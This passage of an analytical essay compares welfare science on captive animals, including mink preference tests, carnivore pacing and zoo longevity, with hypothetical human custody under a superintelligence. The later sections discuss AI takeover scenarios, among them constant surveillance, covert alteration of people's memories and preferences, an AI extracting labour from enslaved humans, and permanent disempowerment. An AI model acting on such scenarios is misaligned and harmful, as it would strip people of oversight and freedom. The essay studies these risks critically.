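The Five Freedoms date back to the 1965 Brambell Report on British farm animals, and Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council adopted them in 1979. They are freedom from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from pain, injury and disease, and from fear and distress, and freedom to express normal behaviour. *Filling gaps in animal welfare assessment through metabolomics* objects that this approach covers only what keepers should avoid. Protecting a tiger from hunger, pain and fear may still leave it with nothing to enjoy.

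The Five Domains model dates from 1994 and has largely met this objection. *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* explains that the model's original purpose was to assess how much an experiment would harm laboratory animals. *Introducing the Mellorater* lists the domains as nutrition and hydration, the physical environment, health and fitness, behavioural interactions, and mental state. Assessors use evidence on the first four to infer the fifth. For example, they record a broken tooth under health and the pain it probably causes under mental state.

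Later versions of the model cover good feelings as well as bad ones. The 2020 version also covers how people treat the animal and gives more attention to agency, the animal's ability to act on its own choices. At least 56 organisations, including the World Association of Zoos and Aquariums, have adopted the model, according to *Updating the Five Provisions*.

The model has two weaknesses. Assessors infer the animal's mental state from the other domains and never observe it, so a wrong inference produces a wrong verdict. The model also assumes hedonism, the philosophical view that only feelings matter to welfare, so it has no place to record harm that captivity might do to an animal that feels fine.

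### Stereotypy and stress hormones

The best-known sign of poor welfare is stereotypy, repetitive behaviour without apparent function, such as a bear pacing the same path for hours. *Changes in Stereotypies* links stereotypy to frustration and to surroundings that are barren or give the animal little control.

Pacing is better evidence of an animal's past conditions than of its current ones. *Using the Welfare Quality® framework to develop a welfare assessment protocol* warns that it can become a habit and continue after conditions have improved. Chimpanzees may also learn some abnormal behaviours from each other. *Prevalence and Incidence of Abnormal Behaviours in Individually Housed Sheep* notes that among animals in equally poor conditions, those that perform the most stereotypies, such as pacing, sometimes seem to cope better.

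Some animals react to bad conditions by becoming inactive, so an animal that never paces may still be unwell. A keeper who looked only for pacing would miss these animals, much as a busy nurse might miss a patient who sits silently all day.

Hormone measurements can mislead, though they seem more objective. Many mammals release cortisol under stress, and researchers can measure it in urine. But *Changes in Stereotypies* reports that animals with long-term problems usually show no rise in cortisol. Cortisol also helps supply energy, so it can rise simply because an animal is moving more.

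### What mink will pay for

A preference test gives more direct evidence of what an animal wants. Researchers make the animal work for access to something, and the amount of work it will do indicates how much it wants that thing. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) used this method in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* to settle an argument about fur farms.

Farms keep mink in wire cages about 90 centimetres long. Wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long and dive for prey. Opponents of fur farming inferred that caged mink must be frustrated, while defenders pointed to the animals' excellent health and breeding.

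*The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, a manuscript version of the article, describes the experiment. Sixteen mink each had a standard farm cage with doors to seven compartments. These held a pool of water 20 centimetres deep, a raised platform, a second nest, toys, a tunnel, and unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space alone. The researchers made the doors heavier each week, until a mink had to push 1.25 kilograms to get in. They then calculated four measures of value:

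- total expenditure: all the work the mink did to reach a compartment;
- reservation price: the heaviest door it would push;
- price elasticity of demand: how fast its visits fell as the door got heavier, measured as the slope of a graph of log visits against log weight;
- consumer surplus: the area under the demand curve, which economists use to estimate how much benefit a buyer gets.

If the slope is −1, doubling the weight halves the number of visits. If it is −0.2, doubling the weight cuts visits by only about 13 per cent, which suggests the mink badly wants what is inside.

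The pool came first on all four measures, but its lead was moderate. The mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total for the pool than for their second favourite, according to Science News' *Consumer survey*.

The researchers also shut 14 of the mink out of some compartments for a day at a time. Cortisol rose by 34 per cent when the mink lost the pool and by 50 per cent when they lost their food, but did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. The manuscript calls the responses to losing the pool and losing food indistinguishable, but its test statistic (t = 2.47, with 14 animals) would normally count as a significant difference. The mink that became most active without the pool also had the largest rises in cortisol. So losing the pool was probably stressful, but the experiment doesn't show that it was as stressful as losing food.

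The mink in this experiment were also familiar with pools, so the results don't show whether a farm mink that has never seen one would miss it. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* asks how anyone can distinguish an indispensable activity from a luxury, and notes that governments are more likely to require pools if they think swimming is indispensable.

Researchers also have to choose carefully how they measure an animal's effort to reach a resource and its use of that resource. Cooper and Mason warn that the time an animal spends with a resource can underestimate its use when access takes a lot of effort. Even a perfect test would measure only what an animal wants now, and an overweight animal may work hard for food that will shorten its life.

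### Working for free food, and control over the enclosure

Some animals work for food even when they could eat the same food from a dish, which scientists call contrafreeloading. This suggests that they want more than the results of their behaviour. In *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage*, grey parrots worked to get pellets out of pipes with small holes, rolling one along the cage floor and pushing or swinging another that hung from the ceiling. Parrots that damaged their own feathers also worked for food, but less than healthy ones did.

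The study concludes that foraging is a need in itself. The animal may instead be checking other sources of food in case the dish is empty tomorrow. Either way, filling the dish doesn't remove the motive to forage. Among the feather-damaging birds, those that foraged longest seemed most likely to improve in plumage, but they may simply have been in better condition.

Experiments on control try to separate the effect of having something from the effect of deciding when to have it. Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) raised some groups of infant rhesus monkeys with levers and other devices that delivered food, water and treats. Other groups received the same things at the same times, whatever they did. The monkeys with control were later less afraid of a mechanical toy monster and explored a strange room more. Because provision was equal, the difference must come from control or from the activity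 of operating the devices. The Rohingya employment experiment kept cash equal between groups for the same reason.

Results from zoo experiments are usually less clear. Owen and colleagues (2005) found that a pair of giant pandas showed less agitation and had lower cortisol when they could move freely between their exhibit and their indoor rooms. But the open doors also gave the pandas more space and somewhere to get away from visitors, so the improvement may not have come from having a choice.

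### Why some species fare worse than others

Zoos feed and protect all their animals, yet some species do well and others don't. In *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, Clubb and Mason (2003) examined whether the way carnivores live in the wild explains the difference. They compared 35 species, from mink to lions, using records of some 300 captive animals, according to Science News' *Carnivores in Captivity*. Species with large home ranges paced more and lost more of their infants. A typical polar bear enclosure is about a millionth the size of the bear's smallest home range, Scientific American reports. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase them out.

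Later work casts doubt on more space as the remedy. *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with newer data on pacing in 27 species and on 13,518 births in 42 species. Range size explained only 18 per cent of the variation in pacing between species, and it no longer predicted deaths among the young.

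A better predictor was how often a species moves around within its range. Bandeli and colleagues treated each home range as a circle and divided the distance the animal travels in a day by the circumference. For a daily distance *d* and a range of area *A*, the ratio is *d* / (2√(π*A*)). A red fox scores 1.17, so it travels far enough each day to go round its range. A wolf scores 0.08 because it uses one part of its range for a while before moving to another. Species with low scores paced more and lost more young. The ratio explained 44 per cent of the variation in pacing even without the polar bear, an extreme case. However, the researchers could calculate it for only 19 of the species with pacing data.

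The distance an animal travels each day did not predict pacing, so a running wheel would probably not help. An itinerant animal must regularly decide when to leave and where to go, and it keeps encountering new places. Bandeli and colleagues therefore suggest giving such animals more control, novelty or mental challenge. Nobody has yet established which works best.

Species differ widely in how well they cope with captivity. Polar bears that pace do so in about half of all observations, and 52 per cent of captive-born cubs die in their first year, compared with an estimated 45 per cent in the wild. Under 26 per cent of red fox cubs die in zoos, compared with 39 to 76 per cent in the wild. American mink, a fairly sedentary species, breed well even on farms, but they worked hard for access to a pool. An animal can therefore adapt well by these standards and still lack something it wants.

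*Nature calls* (Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues, 2021) tested whether intelligence helps parrots adapt to captivity or makes captivity more boring for them. It used an online survey of owners that covered 1,378 pets of 50 species. Species with larger brains for their body size were more prone to stereotypies such as biting the cage bars and pacing. Relative brain size explained 26 per cent of the variation in repetitive mouth movements and 19 per cent of the variation in whole-body stereotypy.

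Feather damage, by contrast, was most common in species whose wild diet takes a lot of handling, such as nuts that a bird has to crack. The parrots may redirect these movements to their own feathers, or processed pellets may lack something the wild diet contains.

Mellor and colleagues call the result on brain size the first empirical evidence that intelligent species can have unmet needs in captivity. The result is suggestive, but brain size did not predict how well parrots bred in captivity. The researchers suspect that inbreeding and other problems hid a real effect. Smaller-brained parrots may be just as unhappy as larger-brained ones but show it by sitting still, though the researchers think this less likely. Species that live in more sociable groups in the wild did not fare worse, which is surprising given how many pet parrots live without other parrots.

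### Do animals live longer in zoos?

Elephants became the standard example of a species that does badly in zoos. *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues) compared 786 females in European zoos with wild African elephants in Amboseli, Kenya, and Asian elephants that worked in Myanmar's timber industry. In the version published in 2008, African females born in zoos lived a median of 17 years, compared with 56 for females in Amboseli, according to National Geographic's *Wild Elephants Live Longer Than Their Zoo Counterparts* (2008). The Amboseli figure falls to 36 if it includes elephants that people killed. National Geographic's *Zoo elephants die much earlier than wild ones* gives the figures for Asian elephants as 19 years in zoos and 42 in Myanmar.

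Clubb and colleagues suspected that stress and obesity contributed to early death in zoo elephants. Asian elephants were more likely to die after a move to another zoo, and the effect of a second move lasted up to six years. Asian elephants born in zoos also died earlier as adults than those caught in the wild. The wild-caught elephants had typically arrived at about three years old, so something before birth or in early infancy seems to have done lasting damage to the zoo-born ones.

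In the Asian comparison, elephants lived longer in Myanmar's logging camps than in European zoos. Both groups were captive, so the comparison does not show that captivity itself shortens lives.

Species360's *ZIMS in Research* describes a newer study of more than 3,000 elephants, which found that survival in zoos now matches or exceeds that of the comparison populations. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL), which led the research, gives larger habitats, better diets and better veterinary care as likely reasons. Both organisations work closely with zoos, but the study measured deaths, which are hard to miscount. In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis, writing for the campaign group Born Free, replies that longer survival does not mean that zoos have solved the elephants' welfare problems or that the elephants are free.

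Elephants are not typical of zoo mammals. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species and found that 84 per cent lived longer in zoos. Species with a fast pace of life, which die young in the wild, often from predation, gained the most. Slow-living species gained less, and a few had shorter lives in zoos. The zoo data on long-lived species came from animals born decades ago, so they partly reflect outdated care.

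All the carnivores Tidière and colleagues studied lived longer in zoos than in the wild, including species prone to pacing. This appears to conflict with Clubb and Mason, partly because the two studies counted different deaths. Tidière and colleagues defined longevity as the age by which 90 per cent of the animals alive at their first birthday had died, which leaves out the infant deaths that were among Clubb and Mason's main evidence.

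Animals that live longer in captivity may not be healthier. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (Cristofari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that male king penguins lived a median of 20.7 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. The researchers also estimated the biological age of 64 living males from chemical marks on the DNA in their blood. Zoo birds appeared between 2.6 and 6.5 years older than wild birds of the same age, probably because they ate regularly and moved less. Zoos seem to have kept frail birds alive that would have died at sea.

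### Captivity as a harm in itself

Philosophers disagree about whether captivity harms a lynx even if it is healthy, never paces, and has a large enclosure with plenty to do.

In *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?* (2009), Alasdair Cochrane argues that animals usually have no interest in liberty for its own sake, because only a being that can form, revise and pursue its own plan of life has such an interest. On this view, although a lynx can want a hare, it can't want a different kind of life, so captivity harms it only by causing suffering or taking away things it would enjoy.

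Lori Gruen, who edited *The Ethics of Captivity* (2014), thinks freedom matters to animals even if they don't make plans for their lives. Free animals choose where to go, whom to be near and when to hide, and even kind keepers take over many of those choices. She also argues that this control can violate an animal's "wild dignity".

Heather Browning and Walter Veit's *Freedom and Animal Welfare* (2021) separates two claims that critics of zoos often conflate. The first is that freedom is good for an animal in itself, so all captivity deprives the animal of something good. The second is that freedom is good only because it brings things such as exercise, interest and company, which a zoo might provide some other way.

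The experiments on control support the claim that freedom is useful to animals, since those with more control seem calmer and bolder. They can't show that freedom is good in itself, because they measure only its effects. Tidière and colleagues ask whether zoo animals experience an enclosure as a small home range or as a limit on their choices. Evidence might help answer that question, but the answer would not settle the matter for someone who thinks an animal can lose its freedom without noticing.

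Cochrane's argument is the most favourable to zoos, and it gives no comfort about confining people, who do make plans for their lives.

### How far the findings apply to humans

Research on captive animals may miss the harm that comes from understanding one's position. A lynx may dislike a fence without understanding that somebody put it there to keep it in. Prisoners know that other people are confining them, and some suffer most when they think about how many years remain. A human kept as an AI's pet would also know they were confined. Understanding can also help a person in ways it can't help a bear, for example by letting them accept a painful injection because they know what it is for.

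Comparisons between species are also a weak basis for predictions about people. The link between brain size and stereotypy holds among parrots, but Mellor and colleagues say it still needs testing in primates. Humans also have ways to occupy themselves in a small room that parrots lack, such as reading, prayer and argument.

The most useful lesson may be that keepers, who have to work out an animal's needs from the outside, can get them wrong for decades. *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?* reports that 79 per cent of studies on enrichment for captive land carnivores concerned food or artificial prey, because keepers assumed that the animals missed hunting. Clubb and Mason's results suggested that the problem was ranging instead, and 20 years later Bandeli and colleagues found that range size was not the real problem either. People can tell their keepers what they miss,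 which should make such mistakes easier to correct. But the men at Halden clearly said they wanted to make their own small decisions, and staff still made most of them.

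## How a superintelligent keeper would differ from human staff

A superintelligence could ask everyone in its custody what they needed and, unlike the officers at Halden, it would have attendants to spare.

The argument from precedent assumes that AI custody would share the features that do harm in human institutions, and that nothing else about it would make up for them. Both assumptions look weaker if the keeper is superintelligent, but such a keeper would also have powers that no matron or prison governor has had.

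### Harms that a capable keeper could remove

Many of the worst conditions in human institutions come from shortages. Norwegian prisons locked people in for most of the day because no officer was free to supervise them, and the foundlings Spitz studied had one nurse for every eight children. An AI that could assign several machines to each person would not have this problem, and would not need to put everyone on one timetable to save money.

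A superintelligent keeper could also know each person far better than staff on rotating shifts do. It might remember that one man likes company at breakfast and that his neighbour can't bear it.

Punishment would matter less as well, since people in AI custody would have committed no crime. The keeper would still want to stop them from building a rival AI, but it might not need threats to do so. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author suggests that people might simply lack direct access to the physical world, which would make them harmless without changing what they could think.

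Dependence is harder to remove. An attendant with enough patience could break the pattern Baltes described by letting a nursing-home resident button her own blouse and talking to her while she did it. But people might still come to rely on a superintelligence just because it was better at everything. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that even an AI acting entirely in people's interests would erode their ability to decide for themselves, because they would get worse results whenever they ignored its advice.

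Krook cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. These self-reports describe effort and don't show that the workers had lost any ability. Still, ability may decline without use, as it does in a shoulder that nobody exercises. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentions the danger of solving too many of the problems that give people meaningful challenges. A keeper could respond by holding back some of its help, but it would then be deciding how much difficulty each person should have.

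### What the keeper might want

A superintelligence could remove most of these harms if it wanted to. It might look after people because it had a use for them, or because it cared about them.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that cares nothing for humans but wants something they produce, such as zinc. In one version, the AI can take whatever it likes and people cannot flee. It can seize everything at once, which leaves people little reason to produce more, or take a moderate share every year, which Thompson calls taxing.

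Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year by seizing everything, *s* the smaller amount it gets in each later year, and *T* the yearly tax. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values next year's zinc compared with this year's. Taxing pays at least as well as seizing if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 10 tonnes, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2. The AI will then tax if *δ* is at least 0.5, meaning it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. On this view, even an AI that enslaved people would give them food, health care and education if that increased what it could extract from them.

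The model works only if human labour is worth more to the AI than it costs. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, it would leave the mining to them because its processing power would be more valuable elsewhere. But it could instead build simple machines to do the mining, which would need no food or schools. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Thompson also suggests that people might pay a self-sufficient AI to limit harms such as pollution, but it is unclear what they could pay with if they had nothing it wanted.

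Even if Thompson's model is right, it gives the AI no reason to look after people who will never produce anything. It also conflicts with the more optimistic case in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. Thompson expects tolerable treatment because the AI needs what people make, while the post's prediction of good treatment is based on a mature superintelligence not needing those things.

Both could be right at different times. An early AI might depend on mines and factories run by people, and a later one might not. In that case, good treatment in the early period would be poor evidence of how people would be treated later, because the AI would no longer depend on their work.

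The post mainly argues that once a superintelligence has decided to keep people and given them some resources, making their lives good would take only a fraction of those resources. The author guesses at a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 2 per cent chance that humanity gets a significant share of the universe, and a 1 per cent chance of outcomes that warp humanity's future in ways people would reject on reflection. That leaves most of the probability on a comfortable but powerless life. The author accepts that the argument fails unless the AI cares about humans at least slightly.

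Yudkowsky and Soares think such slight care would probably be distorted. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI's preferences would affect one another, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them. It might fix humanity's values as they were in the 2020s, or let them change but steer them towards its own odd preferences. If it shared every human value except the love of novelty, it might repeat the same best day endlessly. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, another page on the book's website, adds that an AI might keep people alive against their will, or make one last generation modestly comfortable and stop it from having children.

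These examples illustrate how care could go wrong, but they don't tell us how likely any of them is. An AI that cared about what people said they wanted, and kept asking, would avoid some of them. Even so, an estimate of 1 per cent for warped outcomes looks much too low. Good conditions would take few resources to provide, so an AI could treat people well by their own standards, but this gives it no reason to use those standards instead of its own.

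Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that an AI might also treat humans well in the hope that its successors would do the same for it, but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports the idea.

### Powers that human staff have never had

A superintelligence could watch everyone all the time, which would leave almost no room for the underlife that inmates build where staff aren't looking. Surveillance can also change behaviour even when nobody interferes, because people plan around what it might reveal. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the example of a man shopping online for an engagement ring, who uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't give the surprise away. He could not hide his shopping from a keeper that saw everything. People might forget about the cameras if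 nothing bad ever followed, but they could not be sure that it never would.

Inmates can also influence human staff. They trade favours with one officer, or embarrass another by pointing out that he has broken the prison's own rules. If a governor is harsh, they can wait for the next one. An AI might recognise that it had broken a promise when someone pointed it out, and might care more about keeping its word than an overworked officer does. But if it didn't care, the people in its custody couldn't turn to a kinder colleague or wait for a successor.

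The most important difference would be a superintelligence's greater power to alter people's minds. Hospitals can sedate a patient, and prisons can pressure an inmate into saying he has changed. A superintelligence might be able to change what people want, feel and remember, perhaps so gently that they never notice. It might do this without touching their brains, by choosing what they read and whom they meet.

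A prisoner's statement that he is content is evidence of his welfare because he would probably say otherwise if his life were miserable. Such statements are less reliable when people have lowered their expectations. If a superintelligent keeper could make people say they were content whether or not their lives were going well, their statements would not be evidence of their welfare at all.

Krook compares the problem to the "happy slave" of the American South. Defenders of slavery such as George Fitzhugh claimed that slaves were the happiest people in the world, and visitors who heard them singing at work thought they sounded cheerful. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook goes too far in concluding that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy, but Douglass's evidence does show that outsiders misread the signs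 and that slave owners had an interest in misreading them.

Douglass could correct the owners because he had escaped with his memory and judgement intact. Freedom to speak would not let a person do the same if her keeper had altered her memory and judgement.

Some changes to a person's mind are welcome. *Digital Domination* repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks you for locking up the drink, and someone with severe depression might be glad to have an AI lift it. Such a change should be judged by whether the person wanted it beforehand, understood it and could have it undone. Approval afterwards isn't enough, because the change itself may have produced it.

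### One nursing-home resident under different keepers

Under human staff, the nursing-home resident with the stiff shoulder has a kind but hurried aide who dresses her, and her shoulder gets worse. She is lonely and misses her late husband. But if she dislikes how the aide treats her, she can complain to the manager, or her daughter can look for another home.

Now suppose a superintelligence looks after her and cares about her in the way she would want. Most of what was wrong with the home is gone. The superintelligence treats her shoulder, and until it heals, an attendant waits while she dresses and helps when she asks. She gets up when she likes and sees her sister whenever they both want to. She still misses her husband, and the attendant leaves her alone with his photographs when she wants.

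A superintelligence with a distorted kind of care might mainly want her to feel no distress. When it notices that she cries in the evenings, it makes her memories of her husband fainter. After that she sleeps well and tells her daughter she has never been happier. She would score higher on a questionnaire than she did under the keeper that left her grief alone, though she might have been horrified if anyone had described the plan beforehand.

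Thompson's AI would give her nothing for her own sake, since she produces no zinc, but it might look after her if that made her daughter work better.

Even the best of these keepers could overrule her. Krook imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take someone to a best friend's birthday party because the weather is dangerous. If the superintelligence decided that the pavements were too icy for her to visit her sister, it might well be right about the ice, but she would have no manager to complain to and no other home to move to.

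### Sparrow's argument against a kind keeper

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on what would happen once computers took control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow argues that this would be a disaster for human freedom even if the computers were kind. He relies on the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defends a republican theory of freedom. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

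1. A person is free only if nobody dominates him. It is not enough that nobody happens to be stopping him.
2. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. The basis is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to follow the other's interests as he himself judges them.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices as it pleased, and nobody could stop it.
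4. Kindness affects how it would use this power but doesn't take the power away.
5. So people under a kind superintelligence would be dominated, and therefore unfree.

A dog with a loving owner may have the run of the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it. Republican philosophers say a slave whose master never gives him orders is in the same position. The slave will probably still watch the master's mood and avoid annoying him. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence in the same way, and to struggle to make plans when they don't know how it will react. They would fail Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

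One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere with people only when it served their interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because people are free only if they can contest the decisions of whoever has power over them and, in the end, stop them. He grants that an AI might ask people what they want and then do it, as a civil service does. But a superintelligence would obey only because it chose to, whereas a civil service has to obey.

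*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why better institutions might not help. Citizens tolerate powerful experts, such as central bankers, because a legislature can monitor them, judge their results and take their powers back. People can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary, and they might not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasons. Rost thinks that designers could somewhat limit the scope of such an authority, but that domination under a permanent gap in ability calls for new political theory.

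The objection is harder to answer if the AI could never want to harm people. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that will never want to harm people from one whose design makes it impossible for it to want to. The first still dominates people, in his view, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that the second might leave them free, but doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would be a genuine agent. Such a machine would also have a fixed idea of what is good for people, which might be wrong.

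Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, and it is the weakest part of his argument. It seems odd to call people unfree because of what their keeper would do only if its character were wholly different. But they would have to know that its character was fixed, and a less intelligent species might never be able to check that.

*Digital Domination* discusses the work of Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms can reduce domination because they have no will of their own and leave less to officials' discretion. This may be true of a program that applies a tax rule, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence that pursues goals and decides how much of the universe people may have.

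Other philosophers reject the republican theory itself. *Digital Domination* names Carter and Kramer among those who prefer to define freedom as non-interference. On that definition, the resident is free to visit her sister if nobody stops her, and the keeper's unused power matters only because it might be used. Sparrow suggests that this view is popular partly because it suits the companies that fund AI research, though that would not make it wrong.

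Defenders of non-interference would still have reason to worry, because AI custody could last a very long time. If the keeper had a 0.1 per cent chance of turning against people each year, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* supposes that competent AIs would stop their values from drifting, in which case the yearly risk might fall almost to zero. People would then have a great deal of freedom as non-interference, except where the keeper enforced its limits.

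A superintelligence would choose how much people got and could take it back, and that choice makes its power domination in Pettit's sense. The post's comparison of superintelligent rule to the laws of physics therefore does not answer Sparrow, because nobody chooses the strength of gravity or can change it. The comparison may work better as a prediction about feelings, since people rarely resent gravity and might stop resenting a limit that never changed.

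Sparrow's argument therefore succeeds if freedom means non-domination, except perhaps in the case of an AI that could not want to do harm. It doesn't show that the loss of freedom would outweigh everything else. Krook holds that no reward could compensate for losing one's autonomy, but Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. A woman with a year to live, who already needs permission to go out, might reasonably accept an AI keeper in return for 50 more healthy years.

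## How a whole species in custody would differ from a confined minority

Prisons, hospitals and camps hold a small part of a society while the rest stays free. If a superintelligence held the whole human species, some of what makes those places painful would disappear. For example, a woman who accepted an AI keeper in return for 50 more healthy years would not have to leave anyone behind, because everyone she knew would be in custody too. But most of the outside help that confined people have relied on would also disappear.

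### Who would be inside

People go to prison for crimes and to nursing homes because they are frail. AI custody would take in everyone, so its residents would on average be healthier and less troubled than prisoners or long-stay patients. They would also have no conviction to feel guilty about. So findings from prisons and hospitals probably make custody look worse than it would be for an average person.

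Findings from Antarctic crews and monasteries probably make custody look better than it would be for a whole species, because screening and early departures remove many of the people who would cope badly there. A whole species would include those people, and they couldn't leave. The Japanese American camps are the closest match, because the government chose whom to confine by ancestry alone.

Stigma would mostly disappear under AI custody, because there would be no free people to look down on those confined. A former prisoner has to explain himself to employers who have never been to prison. The difference might matter a great deal. Gibson, Stuart and colleagues (2021), in *Suicide rates for young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people*, examined 127 suicides among Indigenous people aged 10 to 19 in Queensland, Australia. The suicide rate was 2.7 times as high in areas where at least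 a quarter of Indigenous residents reported recent discrimination as in other areas. This is a correlation, but if discrimination caused some of those deaths, a species in which everyone had the same status might avoid that harm. People could still envy the AI or their ancestors.

Most people in AI custody would have their families with them, which is probably their largest advantage over a confined minority. Missing somebody was among the worst problems in every survey of long-term prisoners. Parents could also give their babies responsive care, and communities could keep their languages and religions. Economies might survive too, but jobs may lose their point if the AI can supply the same goods for free.

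### Nobody outside to help

Confined people have often depended on outsiders, such as Norway's Ombud and the campaigners who supported the prisoners on Robben Island. If the whole species were in custody, there would be no human outsiders. A superintelligence could appoint an ombudsman, but he would have only the powers it gave him. Other AIs or aliens might object to how it treated people, but nobody could count on that.

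The effects of custody would also be harder to study if everyone were confined. The Bucharest trial compared children who stayed in institutions with children who moved to families, so it could show that the institutions caused harm. With the whole species in custody, there would be no free group for comparison, and people could judge the effects only against records from before custody, which the AI might control.

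The permanence of custody also counts against it. People would not have the release date that many prisoners work towards, and unlike monks, they would not have chosen the life. The first generation would probably find this hardest, because they would remember what they had lost.

People born in custody would have no memory of life before it. They might feel little distress, but they would also find it harder to judge what they had lost. The children of Japanese American internees could at least ask their parents about the camps, even if many got no answer. After a few centuries of AI custody, nobody could correct a false history from memory, so contentment among later generations would be weak evidence that custody had done no harm.

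### When a place is too large to be a prison

Whether people are confined depends on whether they are free to leave, not on how much space they have. The men on Bastøy could walk around much of an island, but they were still prisoners because officials stopped them from going home. A farmer who has never left his valley is not a prisoner if he is free to leave.

Nearly everyone already lives on a planet they can't leave, and few people feel locked in. If an AI closed off space, rocket engineers would object, but most people's daily lives would not change. It therefore makes sense to say that people are confined when someone else maintains a barrier that stops them from doing things they have reason to want. By that definition, closing off space could confine a few people at first and many more later, as their ambitions or numbers grew.

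The barrier that most people ran into might be a restriction on research rather than a physical one. An AI that feared rivals would restrict AI research long before it needed to stop anyone from travelling, so a computer science student might reach the limit sooner than a pilot.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a fixed share of matter would eventually limit how far human minds could grow and how long a civilisation of a given size could last. In the comments, the author suggests that humanity might exist throughout the reachable universe, within its share of computing power, instead of occupying a separate region. "Confinement" would then be the wrong word, because people would be limited by their share of computing power and not by where they could live.

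### Goffman's features in three forms of custody

The table compares the three forms of custody with the main features of total institutions. The last row is not on Goffman's list, but it is part of what makes these arrangements custody. Nobody has observed any of the three forms, so the entries are judgements about what each would require.

| Feature | Managed enclosure | Self-running reservation | Planet under a ceiling |
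|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier to the world outside | Yes | Yes | Only beyond the Earth |
| One authority over home, work and leisure | Yes | No | No |
| Shared routine and timetable | Optional | No | No |
| Single official plan for all activities | Likely | No | No |
| Separate groups of keepers and kept | Yes | Yes, mostly at the border | Yes, but with little contact |
| Keeper withholds its plans | Possible | Possible | Possible |
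| Entry strips away a person's old life | Yes, for the first generation | Partly, if people have to move | No |
| Residents cannot dismiss the keeper | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A planet under a ceiling would share very few of Goffman's features of total institutions, though an enclosure could share nearly all of them. Findings about ward routines, batch treatment and admission procedures therefore have little bearing on life under a ceiling, but people there would still be unable to remove the AI or lift its limits.

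### Losing influence without walls

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment in a way that covers this case. Humanity loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, even though people might be numerous, healthy and rich. Relying on AI or temporarily handing over decisions is not enough to meet the definition, because people who can still change the rules or replace the system have kept their influence.

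A permanent ceiling would meet this definition if people could not revise it, but a ceiling that the AI reliably lifted whenever people asked arguably would not, since they would still shape their own future in practice. Sparrow would still call them dominated, because the AI could refuse. Permanence is also hard to establish, since people living under a ceiling might never know whether the AI would ever lift it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

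People could lose their influence even if no AI seized power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Workers' pay makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. If AI replaced most human labour, strikes would lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grew rich from AI could then use their money to influence laws that might otherwise restrain them.

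Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but command a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Relative disempowerment could happen without walls, timetables or keepers. It would count as AI custody only if a superintelligence came to set the limits, but it could leave people with as little say as custody would. This argument is theoretical, and governments might prevent the outcome by redistributing income or restricting what AI may decide. An important difference from prisons is that humans would have no bargaining power if nobody needed their work, whereas inmates have some because officers rely on them.

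### Self-government among First Nations in British Columbia

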